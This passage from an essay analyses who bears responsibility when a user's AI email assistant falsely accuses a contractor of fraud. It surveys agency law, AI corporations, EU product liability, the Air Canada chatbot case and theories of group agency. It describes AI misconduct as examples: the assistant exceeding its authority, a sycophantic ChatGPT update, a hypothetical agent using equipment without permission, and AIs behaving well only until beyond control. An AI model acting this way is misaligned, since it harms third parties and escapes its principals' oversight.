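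Ana also had no say in the training that shaped the model's behaviour. After its first round of training, a model has no goal except perhaps predicting the next piece of text. The company then rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that it may urinate in the bedroom. A further round rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as coding tasks. They think this makes models both able and inclined to pursue objectives. Ana's request is one of about half a dozen influences on what the model does. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users, even when they had dangerous ideas. Neither OpenAI nor its users had asked for flattery, but the model's training had rewarded responses that people liked.

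All this makes a good case that the assistant is a separate agent, but even a dog is a separate agent. If a dog bites a postman, its owner may have to pay, but nobody thinks that the owner bit him or that the dog is morally to blame. Ana's assistant could likewise be separate from her and still lack the ability to weigh reasons that the control condition requires. Arbel and colleagues accept this and claim only that treating AIs as agents is a better way to predict and shape their behaviour than treating them as mere software.

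### What agency law would imply

The law already has detailed rules for delegates. In the United States, the standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It describes agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has told it. Ana told her assistant to handle routine client messages. A sensible human assistant would not have taken that to cover an accusation of fraud, so the accusation was probably unauthorised.

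That doesn't clear Ana, because a principal can also be bound by apparent authority, which depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of something the principal did. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can be liable for a false and damaging statement that an agent makes with apparent authority. Ana's case is unusual because the client thought no agent was involved, and lawyers developed these rules for delegates whom people could tell apart from their principals. A court would probably still hold it against Ana that she had given the assistant her own email account.

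Ana could also ratify the accusation afterwards. If she reads the message in the morning, finds out that it is baseless and lets it stand because she wanted to be rid of the contractor anyway, the law treats it as if she had authorised it from the start. Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, so she can't ratify a message she hasn't discovered.

The most important rule for the contractor is vicarious liability, which makes even careful employers pay for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of employment. That scope can include acts the employer has forbidden. It excludes acts employees do purely for their own ends, which is why a California court in 1995 did not hold a hospital vicariously liable for a sexual assault by an employee. A false statement in a work email is a much more ordinary lapse, so Ana would probably have to pay for it if the assistant were her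 employee.

But the rule generally covers employees, whose employer controls how they work, and not independent contractors. Ana controls what her assistant works on, but the provider largely determines how it works. The arrangement is a bit like hiring from a temp agency that may send a different worker each morning with the same name and notes.

The larger difficulty is that an agent in law has to be a person, meaning something that can have legal rights and duties. The commentary to the *Restatement* treats computer programs, for the present, as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. An AI assistant can't consent to work for Ana or owe her loyalty. A human employee who commits a wrong at work is personally liable alongside the employer, but the contractor can't sue the assistant, and Ana can't make it reimburse her for what she pays him.

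Vicarious liability also requires someone else to have committed a wrong. If the assistant has no legal duties, it can't have breached one, so strictly there is nothing for Ana to be vicariously liable for. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who sent the same message would have been careless. That seems workable for an email, since most people know roughly how careful a human assistant should be before accusing someone of fraud. It is less workable for tasks that no human does in the same way.

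### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think that holding people like Ana liable is necessary but won't be enough. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, it may make sense to hold Wal-Mart liable, for instance if it hired carelessly. But it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knew about the attack in advance and could have chosen not to carry it out. They argue that AI agents will create the same problem. Users can't predict or watch every decision, and an agent that needed constant watching wouldn't be worth having. So they think the law should be able to penalise the AI itself.

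Treating the model as a separate agent would require a legal way to identify which AI did what, in two senses. Thin identity reliably links an AI system's act to a human principal, much as identity checks link a bank account to a customer. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable goals.

The article opens with a story set in 2030. Someone taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up their home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult a GPT model and a cluster of cheap Qwen models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's equipment without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the version of Claude that approved the connection. Thin identity would let the FBI find a human, but not work out which AI or group of AIs to penalise to prevent it from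 happening again.

To deter an agent, a penalty has to set back that agent's goals. Suppose people always blame one of two identical twins for what the other does. If the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't deter her. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent. The same is true of copies of a model, but nobody can yet reliably determine the copies' goals by looking inside them.

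### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that would lead AIs to sort themselves into groups with shared goals. Like any other company, an A-corp would own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AIs would run it.

An A-corp would act through digital certificates. Its owner gives an AI manager a secret cryptographic key that lets it do anything the A-corp may lawfully do. The manager can issue more limited tokens to other AIs, allowing one to inspect the network settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop checks each token against a public registry, and a transaction beyond the token's limits fails. An AI's act counts as the A-corp's if and only if the AI uses the A-corp's credentials, and the A-corp can't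 plead that a junior AI went too far with them.

Fines are meant to work because of what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If a court takes 10,000 euros from an A-corp, the AIs in charge can do less of what they were trying to do. A competent AI manager will therefore avoid breaking the law even if it doesn't value the law.

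The manager will also be careful about sharing its key, since an AI with other goals could spend the A-corp's money on them or get the A-corp sued. An AI trying to book a flight to Istanbul might let an AI that prefers Copenhagen research taxis to the airport, but not buy the tickets. Some managers will misjudge this, and their A-corps will run out of money and close. Most surviving A-corps will have AIs that work toward the same goals, so each A-corp will behave like a single agent without anyone needing to examine its AIs' goals.

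Owners would normally lose no more than their stake. But courts can already "pierce the veil" of a company and reach its owners' personal assets if the owners gave it too little capital, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide fraud. Courts could do the same with A-corps. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence and for wrongs they ordered. Arbel and colleagues hope that limited liability would attract people to A-corps at first. Eventually they want the law to require A-corps for AIs that act in public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its certificate beforehand.

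Registration is the less radical half of the proposal, and American legislators have begun to consider something like it. Forkast reports that the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would create a framework for registering agents under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. As of July, it had not become law.

### Would an AI respond to a fine?

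Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that they attribute wants and fears to machines that have neither. They reply that their argument depends only on how the machines behave. AI agents already change their approach when a tool fails or a method costs too much, and a fine is another cost. They have also built an online simulation in which real language models change their choices as the legal payoffs change.

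The simulation is some evidence, but a model can respond only to payoffs reflected in its weights, memory or input. A fine can therefore change what the assistant does the next night only if it enters the memory or input, or if the provider trains the model on such cases. Arbel and colleagues accept that the AI must receive information about the penalty, and they suggest training whole A-corps to respond to legal incentives. But that would make the provider responsible for whether fines work.

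The second objection is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop, and that A-corps would help it gain that power by giving it property. The reply is that an A-corp's property is visible to legal authorities and can be seized, that a legal way to get rich makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to defend a legal order they profit from. This is plausible as long as courts can enforce their judgments, but the objection is about an AI that courts can no longer control.

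Finally, A-corps might end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban them from critical sectors. This assumes voters would still have more power than very rich A-corps, which people who raise this objection doubt.

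### An A-corp for Ana's assistant

The main problem in Ana's case differs from those objections. The contractor can easily find a human principal, because the message came from Ana's own address. If anything, the address links the message to Ana too strongly, since the message would look the same if she had written it herself.

This view is hard to apply to Ana's assistant because nearly everything it uses belongs to her. Suppose she registers an A-corp for it and puts in 500 euros. That night the assistant writes to the client through her email account, as before. It doesn't need the A-corp's certificate to do this, so under Arbel and colleagues' rules the A-corp has not acted. If the contractor sues the A-corp anyway, he can argue that Ana mixed its assets with hers and gave it far too little capital, which are two of the usual grounds for piercing the veil. If he succeeds, his claim will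 again be against Ana.

The threat of a fine wouldn't deter the assistant either. It doesn't depend on the 500 euros, because it works with Ana's laptop and accounts, and she pays the subscription. She could also take the money back. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might pay herself all of an A-corp's assets and close it if the AI's goals diverged from hers. They add that if the A-corp were doing well, she might prefer to let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a sort of salary. Ana's assistant would probably have no use for a salary.

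The scheme could work if Ana gave the assistant its own email address, money and memory, and if its messages went out under the A-corp's name. The client might then have been more sceptical of an accusation from Ana's software. But Ana and the assistant would no longer act under one identity or share a memory, so they wouldn't be a human-AI hybrid agent. This may be a good reason to keep people and their assistants apart, but it doesn't help with pairs that are already joined.

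### Registered capital

A more modest idea is to make sure there is money to pay victims. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI could then be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's main precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself and a court seize and sell it to pay the judgment. The law allows this because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

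For AI agents with a known owner, they suggest a "digital peculium". In ancient Rome, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the peculium, for doing business, and the owner was liable only up to its value. An AI agent would similarly have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. Unlike an A-corp's fines, this money would compensate people even if the AI were indifferent to money.

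The contractor would welcome an insurance policy that covered his 10,000 euros, but he should be wary of the cap. In Roman law, the cap applied to business debts, but if a slave committed a wrong such as theft, the owner had to either pay for it in full or hand over the slave. The second option would not help the contractor, who has no use for Ana's assistant.

Leibo and colleagues are more worried about agents with no traceable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives the person who set it up. They would let courts seize such an agent's capital or "arrest" its software. They also point out that an agent under sanctions could copy itself and start again with new credentials, much as some company directors leave debts behind in one company and open another.

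Ana's assistant isn't ownerless. A more important limit for her case is that the paper defines "agent" as the interaction history, data, tools and connecting code, and assumes that the providers of the underlying models are already accountable. It therefore doesn't cover the overnight update, which may be what went wrong.

### The provider's share

Ana's provider trained the model and then replaced it that evening. Few employers have that much influence over an employee's character. If the assistant is a delegate, the company that produced it shares responsibility for what it does. European law is about to make some of these companies easier to sue.

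The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

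The 1985 directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The new directive, which replaces it, removes that defence where the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update that safety required. So Ana's provider couldn't argue that the assistant was fine when she bought it. A substantial update can also count as putting a new product on the market, which might bring an older assistant under the new rules. The directive's preamble adds that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, which leaves a provider little room to blame the model.

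Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Disclosure would help establish whether the old weights would have produced the same message, though it is not clear that a court could make a provider run the old model again.

The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes, such as family photos. The contractor lost 10,000 euros of work, which is a purely economic loss, so the directive doesn't cover it. He would have to rely on the national law of defamation or negligence, and Ana couldn't use the directive to recover what she paid him.

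American regulators have approached providers through consumer protection law. Under a proposed FTC policy statement, AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers. The statement treats how a company shapes a model as the company's own conduct, but it concerns deliberate distortion, and nothing suggests that Ana's provider intended the false accusation.

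### The defence that the AI acted by itself

If the model is a separate agent, a company might hope to avoid liability by blaming it. Air Canada made the best-known attempt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. The airline refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

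Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably believed it. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

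In the decision, "separate legal entity" is Rivers's interpretation of an argument that Air Canada never explained, but the phrase has since become famous as the airline's own claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), repeats a BBC report that attributes it to Air Canada. The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. So the case shows that calling a chatbot a separate agent doesn't excuse the company that uses it, but it doesn't refute the view that the chatbot is one.

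California has since turned this into a statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The law covers both Ana and her provider if either is sued in California.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier version of the bill. They feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI, including evidence of causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The final text expressly allows all three. Ana could therefore still argue that she couldn't have foreseen an accusation, or that the provider's update was mostly to blame. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the bill prohibits, so the law probably changes few outcomes.

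The clause on shared fault refers to "any other person or entity". Ana's assistant is neither, so a court can't assign it a percentage of the blame. An A-corp would be an entity, so Ana could presumably ask the court to reduce her share by the A-corp's share. The contractor would then have to collect that part from the A-corp, so the A-corp's ability to pay would matter.

In September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took the same position as California. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his view that businesses can't give up responsibility by giving software the power to act. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes from the same remarks, in which Ferguson thought that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That is surely right, but the hard cases are those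 in which the tool does something nobody told it to do, as when Ana's assistant made an accusation.

Existing law handles some of them less well. At a Senate hearing around the same time, the law professor Paul Ohm agreed that what AI agents do is not independent of their creators, but pointed out that American hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody meant it to enter, the law may not recognise anyone as having the required intent. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt that current American law covers rogue agents.

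Treating AI as only ever a tool creates a problem when a wrong requires a guilty mind, because the user may not have one and the law doesn't attribute one to the software. Ana's case raises this problem to a lesser degree, because carelessness can be enough for defamation.

### What Ana owes as a principal

On this view, the assistant accused the contractor, and Ana answers for it as an employer would. She gave it the job of writing to clients, and it did that job badly while trying to serve her. She should withdraw the accusation and pay the 10,000 euros, even if she chose a good assistant and gave it sensible instructions. Current law won't hold her liable as an employer, since the assistant isn't a person, but a court could reach a similar result by finding that she was careless herself.

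She deserves less blame than she would if the message were her own act. She can be at fault only as a principal, for example by giving the assistant too broad a permission, never checking its work, or ignoring a notice that the model was about to change. If she did none of these things, she owes the contractor money and an explanation but has nothing to feel guilty about. She can then try to recover the money from the provider if the update caused the message and the terms she accepted allow such a claim.

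An employer in Ana's position could also confront the employee, who might apologise to the contractor or lose their job. Ana can delete the false entry and stop using the assistant, which protects her other clients. But neither step holds the assistant accountable for what it did. If the provider has updated the model again by the time the contractor finds out, the version that wrote the message may no longer be in service.

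## The view that the pair is one responsible agent

Each of the views so far attributes the accusation to either Ana or the assistant. Some philosophers and social theorists would instead attribute it to the two of them together, as one agent, because neither could have made it alone. Ana knew of no overbilling, so she had no accusation to make. The assistant had one, but the client would probably have ignored it if it had come from an unknown chatbot. The message cost the contractor 10,000 euros because it combined the assistant's mistake with Ana's good name.

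### Extended agency

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist Hanson (2009) starts from the principle that whoever carries out an act is responsible for it. Most people in the modern West assume that only individual humans carry out acts, and that computers, dogs and hammers are just things they use. Hanson calls the ethical side of this assumption moral individualism. Under the rival theory, extended agency, the agent consists of all the people and things an act requires. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent is the student, the database, and the hardware and software that connect them.

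Hanson argues that moral individualism is only a few centuries old and peculiar to the West. In many societies, people have retaliated against any member of an offender's clan. This shows that people can think about responsibility differently, but clan feuds are a poor argument for doing so.

Hanson's central example is a murder in which one conspirator provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson holds that the responsibility belongs to the two people and the car as a whole, and calls this joint responsibility. He accepts that responsibility requires awareness and freedom of choice, which only the humans had, so he doesn't think the car is responsible by itself. But he argues that there is nothing to be responsible for unless the killing happens, and it couldn't have happened without the car.

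That last step would also imply that the victim is part of the responsible agent, because the killing couldn't have happened if the victim hadn't run into the street. Nobody thinks that, so being necessary for a deed isn't enough to make something part of the agent responsible for it.

A moral individualist would say that the car is only causally responsible, while the conspirators are also morally responsible. Hanson replies that we can draw this distinction only if we can tell what each part did, which may become impossible once a system learns from experience. We would then have to hold the whole responsible, as we already do with people. For example, we hold a thief responsible without trying to work out how much of the theft came from genes, childhood or passing impulse.

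This is a better argument, and it fits some human-AI pairs well. If Ana and her assistant spend an afternoon rewriting each other's sentences, it may be impossible to tell which of them first implied that the contractor was overcharging. The argument fits the overnight message poorly, because Ana was asleep and a log could show which memory entry the assistant used and what it wrote.

Hanson's theory also gives no reason to limit the agent to two members. In a footnote, he allows us to ignore components that hardly matter, such as the make of the car, or that are always there, such as gravity, but the provider's update is neither kind. If the old weights would not have produced the message, the provider's participation was as necessary as Ana's, and calling the agent a pair leaves out the member with the most power over it.

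Cash (2010), in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, asks whether extended entities can be moral agents alongside, or instead of, the individuals people normally hold responsible. Cash draws on feminist philosophers who argue that people's ability to govern their own lives depends on their relationships and social surroundings, which can support or damage it. On this basis, Cash treats thought and responsibility as fundamentally communal, with individual responsibility as a special case. This is a good reason to look at Ana's surroundings, including what the provider told her about updates. But a society that accepts this view still has to decide which combinations of people and things to hold responsible.

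The extended mind thesis doesn't settle that either. Tomczyk (2023) argues in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* that someone can accept that devices partly constitute a person's mental states without accepting that the agent extends into them. The claim that the pair acted therefore needs a separate argument, and the best candidate comes from the study of companies and other organised groups.

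### When a group is an agent

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company that ran it was sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses the case to argue that some groups can be responsible over and above their members. For the company to be responsible, however, it must be the kind of thing that can bear responsibility. A shortfall in individual responsibility isn't enough to prove that the company was responsible, because some harms may unfortunately have too few people to blame.

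The pair must at least be an agent, which for List means having something like beliefs and goals and being able to act on them. Pedestrians caught in a stampede are not an agent. Neither are workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. List thinks we have reason to regard a group as a real agent if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one.

One reason this is sometimes necessary is that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have proved general results about this. Suppose three directors agree that a contractor has overbilled if he billed for ten days, worked fewer than ten, and had no agreement that covered the difference. They vote on each point.

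| | Billed for ten days | Worked fewer than ten | No agreement | Did he overbill? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, judging by the three votes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so a firm that reasons from its votes will conclude that he overbilled, although every director thinks he didn't. If the firm then accuses him, the accusation doesn't express any director's opinion.

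A pair can't do this by majority vote, but a shared memory can have a similar effect. Suppose Ana mentions in a message that the contractor was away for a week, and the assistant files an invoice that covers the same week. The records now imply something that neither Ana nor the assistant has concluded. But before the assistant can write to the client about it, it has to read both records and draw the conclusion, and then one member of the pair holds the view. In the original case, the assistant wrote the false entry itself, so we can explain the whole message without treating the pair as an agent.

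The pair looks more like an agent from the client's side. After years of replies shaped by Ana's corrections and the assistant's habits, the client may best predict what comes from her address by imagining a single correspondent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) treats such predictive success as evidence of agency, though not proof. The evidence is weak here, since the client imagines a single correspondent mainly because they don't know there are two.

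### Three conditions for responsibility

Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility, as the example of the dog showed. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) proposes three further conditions, and Piovarchy's *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (2023) applies them to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. First, the group must face a morally significant choice, and Volkswagen did because extra pollution harms other people. Second, it must have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and Volkswagen knew the consequences of breaking the law. Third, it must have the control to choose between them, and nobody forced Volkswagen to cheat.

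Ana and her assistant faced a morally significant choice. They could accuse a man of fraud, check with him first, or answer the client without mentioning him.

Whether they could judge these options depends on whether we may combine what each of them knew and understood. Courts sometimes do this for companies. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. On that approach, if Ana remembered seeing the contractor at work on the disputed days, the pair had evidence that the accusation was false.

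Moral understanding is harder to pool. List's 2021 paper compares companies with AI systems and suggests that a company is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. Both can be what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that others can challenge their actions with moral reasons and get a justification or a change of course. Ethics committees and compliance departments help companies do this. In 2021 List thought AI systems were still far from being moral agents. Today's assistants can discuss at length whether an accusation is fair and will often withdraw it when someone points out a problem, so they are conversable at least in an everyday sense.

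Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, don't think any such ability would be enough. They argue that a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would still lack autonomy, because it is a product of engineering. They add that if robots can't be moral agents, robots can't be partially responsible either, and they also deny that hybrids can be morally responsible. Parents and schools shape people's values too, so the argument depends on an important difference between upbringing and engineering. For Ana's assistant there plausibly is one, because engineers could replace its character overnight, and parents generally can't do that to a child.

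But perhaps only one member of the pair needs to understand morality. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a group of humans and AI agents can understand morality through its human members, but that it is to blame for an act only if it could apply that understanding to the act. This requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the act about. Ana, the pair's only human, was asleep when the message went out. If the assistant had held the message until morning and Ana had approved it without much thought, the pair would have had a chance to judge it. It is much harder to say that the pair had that chance overnight, unless setting up the permission months earlier counts as an appropriate role.

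The pair's control is also doubtful. Ana could have required approval for the message, and the assistant could have declined to write it, but an outsider had changed how the assistant makes such choices a few hours earlier. Similarly, a company whose supplier could replace half its board overnight might still be an agent, but it might be unclear who was running it.

Piovarchy thinks that conditions like these excuse too much. He imagines ACME Co., whose founders set up its decision-making so that it can't consider reasons that favour the environment over profits. When it pollutes the groundwater in the Amazon, it can't do otherwise, but villagers there still blame it, partly for being unable to consider their interests. Piovarchy proposes blaming a group when its act reflects an objectionable judgement, such as that the villagers' suffering doesn't matter, even if the group couldn't have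 judged differently.

Suppose Ana had told her assistant to care only about keeping clients happy. The accusation might then reflect the judgement that a contractor's reputation doesn't matter, and Piovarchy could blame the pair for it. Most people would also blame Ana, who wrote the instruction. In the original case, the message seems to reflect a factual error more than contempt for anyone.

### Could the pair answer for itself?

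Accountability is more practical than blame, and the contractor first needs someone to write to. He has Ana's email address, which is also the pair's, but the assistant reads the mail sent there. If it treats his complaint as routine, the reply may come from the same software that accused him. A company can pass a complaint to someone who wasn't involved, but in this pair only Ana could be that person.

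He also needs answers he can believe. Ana can honestly say that she doesn't know why the message went out. The assistant can give a fluent explanation of why it wrote the message, but it would be relying on its records of that night, much as a stranger would, and its weights may have changed since. Its explanation could therefore be plausible and wrong. The records are better evidence than either member's account, provided nobody has edited them.

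The pair must also last long enough to be held responsible. Volkswagen still existed and could pay after its engineers and executives had left. Ana can end the pair by cancelling a subscription, without first settling its debts as the owners of a company that is closing down must. The contractor can then still pursue Ana, but no longer the pair.

### What a sanction would reach

A fine would come out of Ana's bank account, because the pair has no other money. An algorithmic corporation would have its own funds only if Ana separated the assistant's affairs from hers. The provider would lose nothing and would keep collecting her subscription.

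Imprisonment would even more clearly fall on Ana, because the assistant could keep answering her clients while she was in prison unless someone disconnected it.

Deleting the pair's memory would also punish mostly Ana, even though it looks like a punishment for the AI half. A court could sensibly order her to delete only the false entry, as a correction. But if it ordered her to delete everything, she would lose six years of messages and much of what makes the assistant useful to her. On the view that her archive is part of her mind, the court would be damaging her memory, which no legal system does to people who make false accusations. The assistant's weights would stay the same, so it could make a similar mistake with its next set of notes. Deleting everything might also destroy the contractor's best evidence.

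Only the provider can retrain the weights, so an order to retrain them would fall on the provider. Retraining would also change the assistant of everyone else who uses the model, including people whose assistants have never accused anyone. The FTC imposed something similar in 2021, when it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete models and algorithms built with its users' photos. That made sense because Everalbum had done something wrong. If the update caused the false accusation, retraining would address the cause, but it would be a sanction on the provider, which isn't part of the pair. Retraining would reach this pair alone only if Ana ran her own copy of the weights, and she would then have to do it or pay for it.

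Hanson describes a sanction that suits the pair better, which is to separate its members. Courts suspend the licences of reckless drivers, and parents take a toy away from a child who is hitting things with it. Hanson sees these measures as directed at the combination of driver and car, or child and toy, since neither part would have caused the trouble alone. A court could similarly forbid Ana to let an assistant write to clients for a year. This would prevent a repeat without affecting the provider's other customers or destroying any records. But the burden would fall on Ana, who would have to answer her own email for the year, just as a suspended licence burdens the driver and not the car.

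### Does blaming the pair just mean blaming Ana?

Any sanction that hurts either member of the pair hurts Ana. She is also the only one of the two who can clearly feel guilty, or apologise and mean it. So holding the pair responsible may seem to be an indirect way of holding Ana responsible. List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that because we can't punish a machine, we can't hold it responsible. Piovarchy reports that another philosopher, Thompson, objects to blaming groups of humans for a similar reason. A group can conclude that it has done wrong and issue an apology, but Thompson thinks that people who blame a wrongdoer want the wrongdoer to care, and that groups can't care about people.

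Hanson answers that responsibility can't depend on punishment, because a criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty before it considers the sentence. Courts do follow that order, but whether a sentence would serve any purpose also affects what they put on trial. They don't try cars, for example, partly because sentencing one would be pointless.

The corporate reply is more persuasive. Companies have no feelings of their own either, and people hold them responsible all the time. Storrs-Fox discusses the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. After an inquiry published its final report in 2024, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, apologised on behalf of the state. Sunak was a child when most of the infections happened, so he was hardly expressing his own guilt. A representative can therefore express a group's guilt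 without being personally guilty. Similarly, a company pays a fine from its own funds, and the shareholders who ultimately bear the cost needn't have done anything wrong.

Much of this doesn't carry over to Ana. Sunak could apologise for the state because it existed before him and had acted without him. If Ana apologises for the pair, she is apologising for something that she set up and that acted with her permission. The state, unlike the pair, also has its own money.

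The best reason for blaming the state was that so many people had contributed, each perhaps only a little, that their individual blame added up to far less than the harm warranted. A pair has only one human member whose share could be too small. Storrs-Fox also considers whether we could ignore the AI agents in a mixed organisation and blame its human members as a group. He thinks we often couldn't, because without the AI agents those people might not form a group with goals of its own, just as a company's left-handed employees don't. But if we take the assistant out of Ana's pair, we are left with Ana, who is already an agent.

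The obstacle to holding the pair responsible is that Ana and her assistant share an identity, not that the pair has only two members. The more completely they share it, the less there is for a court to hold responsible apart from Ana. In many countries, one person can own and run a limited company, and the company can still owe money that its owner doesn't. The company is separate from its owner because it has its own name, accounts and funds.

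List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility, possibly backed by money or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI asks too much of the technology, and that transferring liability fills a gap only where there are already independent grounds for group responsibility. Ana would be the obvious representative for her pair, so the proposal would ensure that the contractor was paid, but it wouldn't show that anyone other than Ana should pay him.

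### Responsibility as something people owe each other

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single responsible agent. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues write in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* that most accounts of collective responsibility require the members to know that they belong to a collective, to intend the outcome as that collective, and to contribute to it. Ana contributed, but she didn't intend the accusation, and it is unclear whether the assistant can see itself as a member of a collective.

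Lyreskog and colleagues suggest looking at the relationships between the parties. In their sense, responsibility is always to someone, and they care more about what people should do next than about whom to blame. If P is responsible to Q for X in this forward-looking sense, P owes it to Q to make sure X happens. Ana, for example, owes it to the contractor to make sure the client learns the truth. The provider arguably owes it to Ana to tell her before it changes the model, and owes it to both of them to find out whether the update caused the problem.

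*Behind the Paper*, a post about a 2026 article on human-AI "co-agency", makes this approach more concrete by naming four features to examine: who takes the initiative, how far the AI's decisions extend, how people supervise it, and who is accountable. Ana's arrangement looks poor on all four. The assistant could act without a prompt from her, "routine" had no clear limit, nobody supervised the assistant at night, and nobody had agreed in advance who would answer for a mistake. She could have noticed most of this before anything went wrong.

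In a related legal discussion, *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* (2023) asks whether the law could treat an association of humans and algorithms as a collective actor, and whether its accountability should be centralised or distributed. A central actor would be more convenient for the contractor, who could make one claim instead of dividing it between Ana and a distant software company. Distributed responsibility probably describes what happened that night more accurately, but it is of little use to him unless someone also decides who pays the 10,000 euros, which a duty to do better next time doesn't settle.

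### What the pair owes the contractor

On this view, Ana and her assistant accused the contractor together. She can't blame the assistant alone, because the accusation came from an arrangement that she belongs to and benefits from, but she doesn't have to say that it was her own opinion. In an accurate apology, she would say that she and her assistant work as one, that together they accused him falsely, and that she withdraws the accusation.

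She should also pay him the full 10,000 euros, since the assistant has nothing to contribute.

How much blame the pair deserves is less clear. By Storrs-Fox's standard, it probably deserves little for the message itself, because Ana, its only human member, had no chance to judge the message. Ana may still deserve some blame for setting up a pair that could accuse people while she slept. Before the assistant writes to another client, she should make it get her approval for any message that says something damaging about a third party. If she refuses, a court that took this view would have good reason to separate her from the assistant.

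## The view that some responsibility falls to no one

Suppose everyone in Ana's case behaved fairly well. Most sensible people would have given the assistant the same permission, the false entry sat where Ana had no reason to look, and the provider tested its update before releasing it. The contractor still lost 10,000 euros of work to a false accusation, and it seems a person should answer for that. People who believe in responsibility gaps think there may be nobody who deserves the blame, and that finding someone to pay the contractor wouldn't change this.

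### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) gave the best-known argument for such gaps in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they control it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
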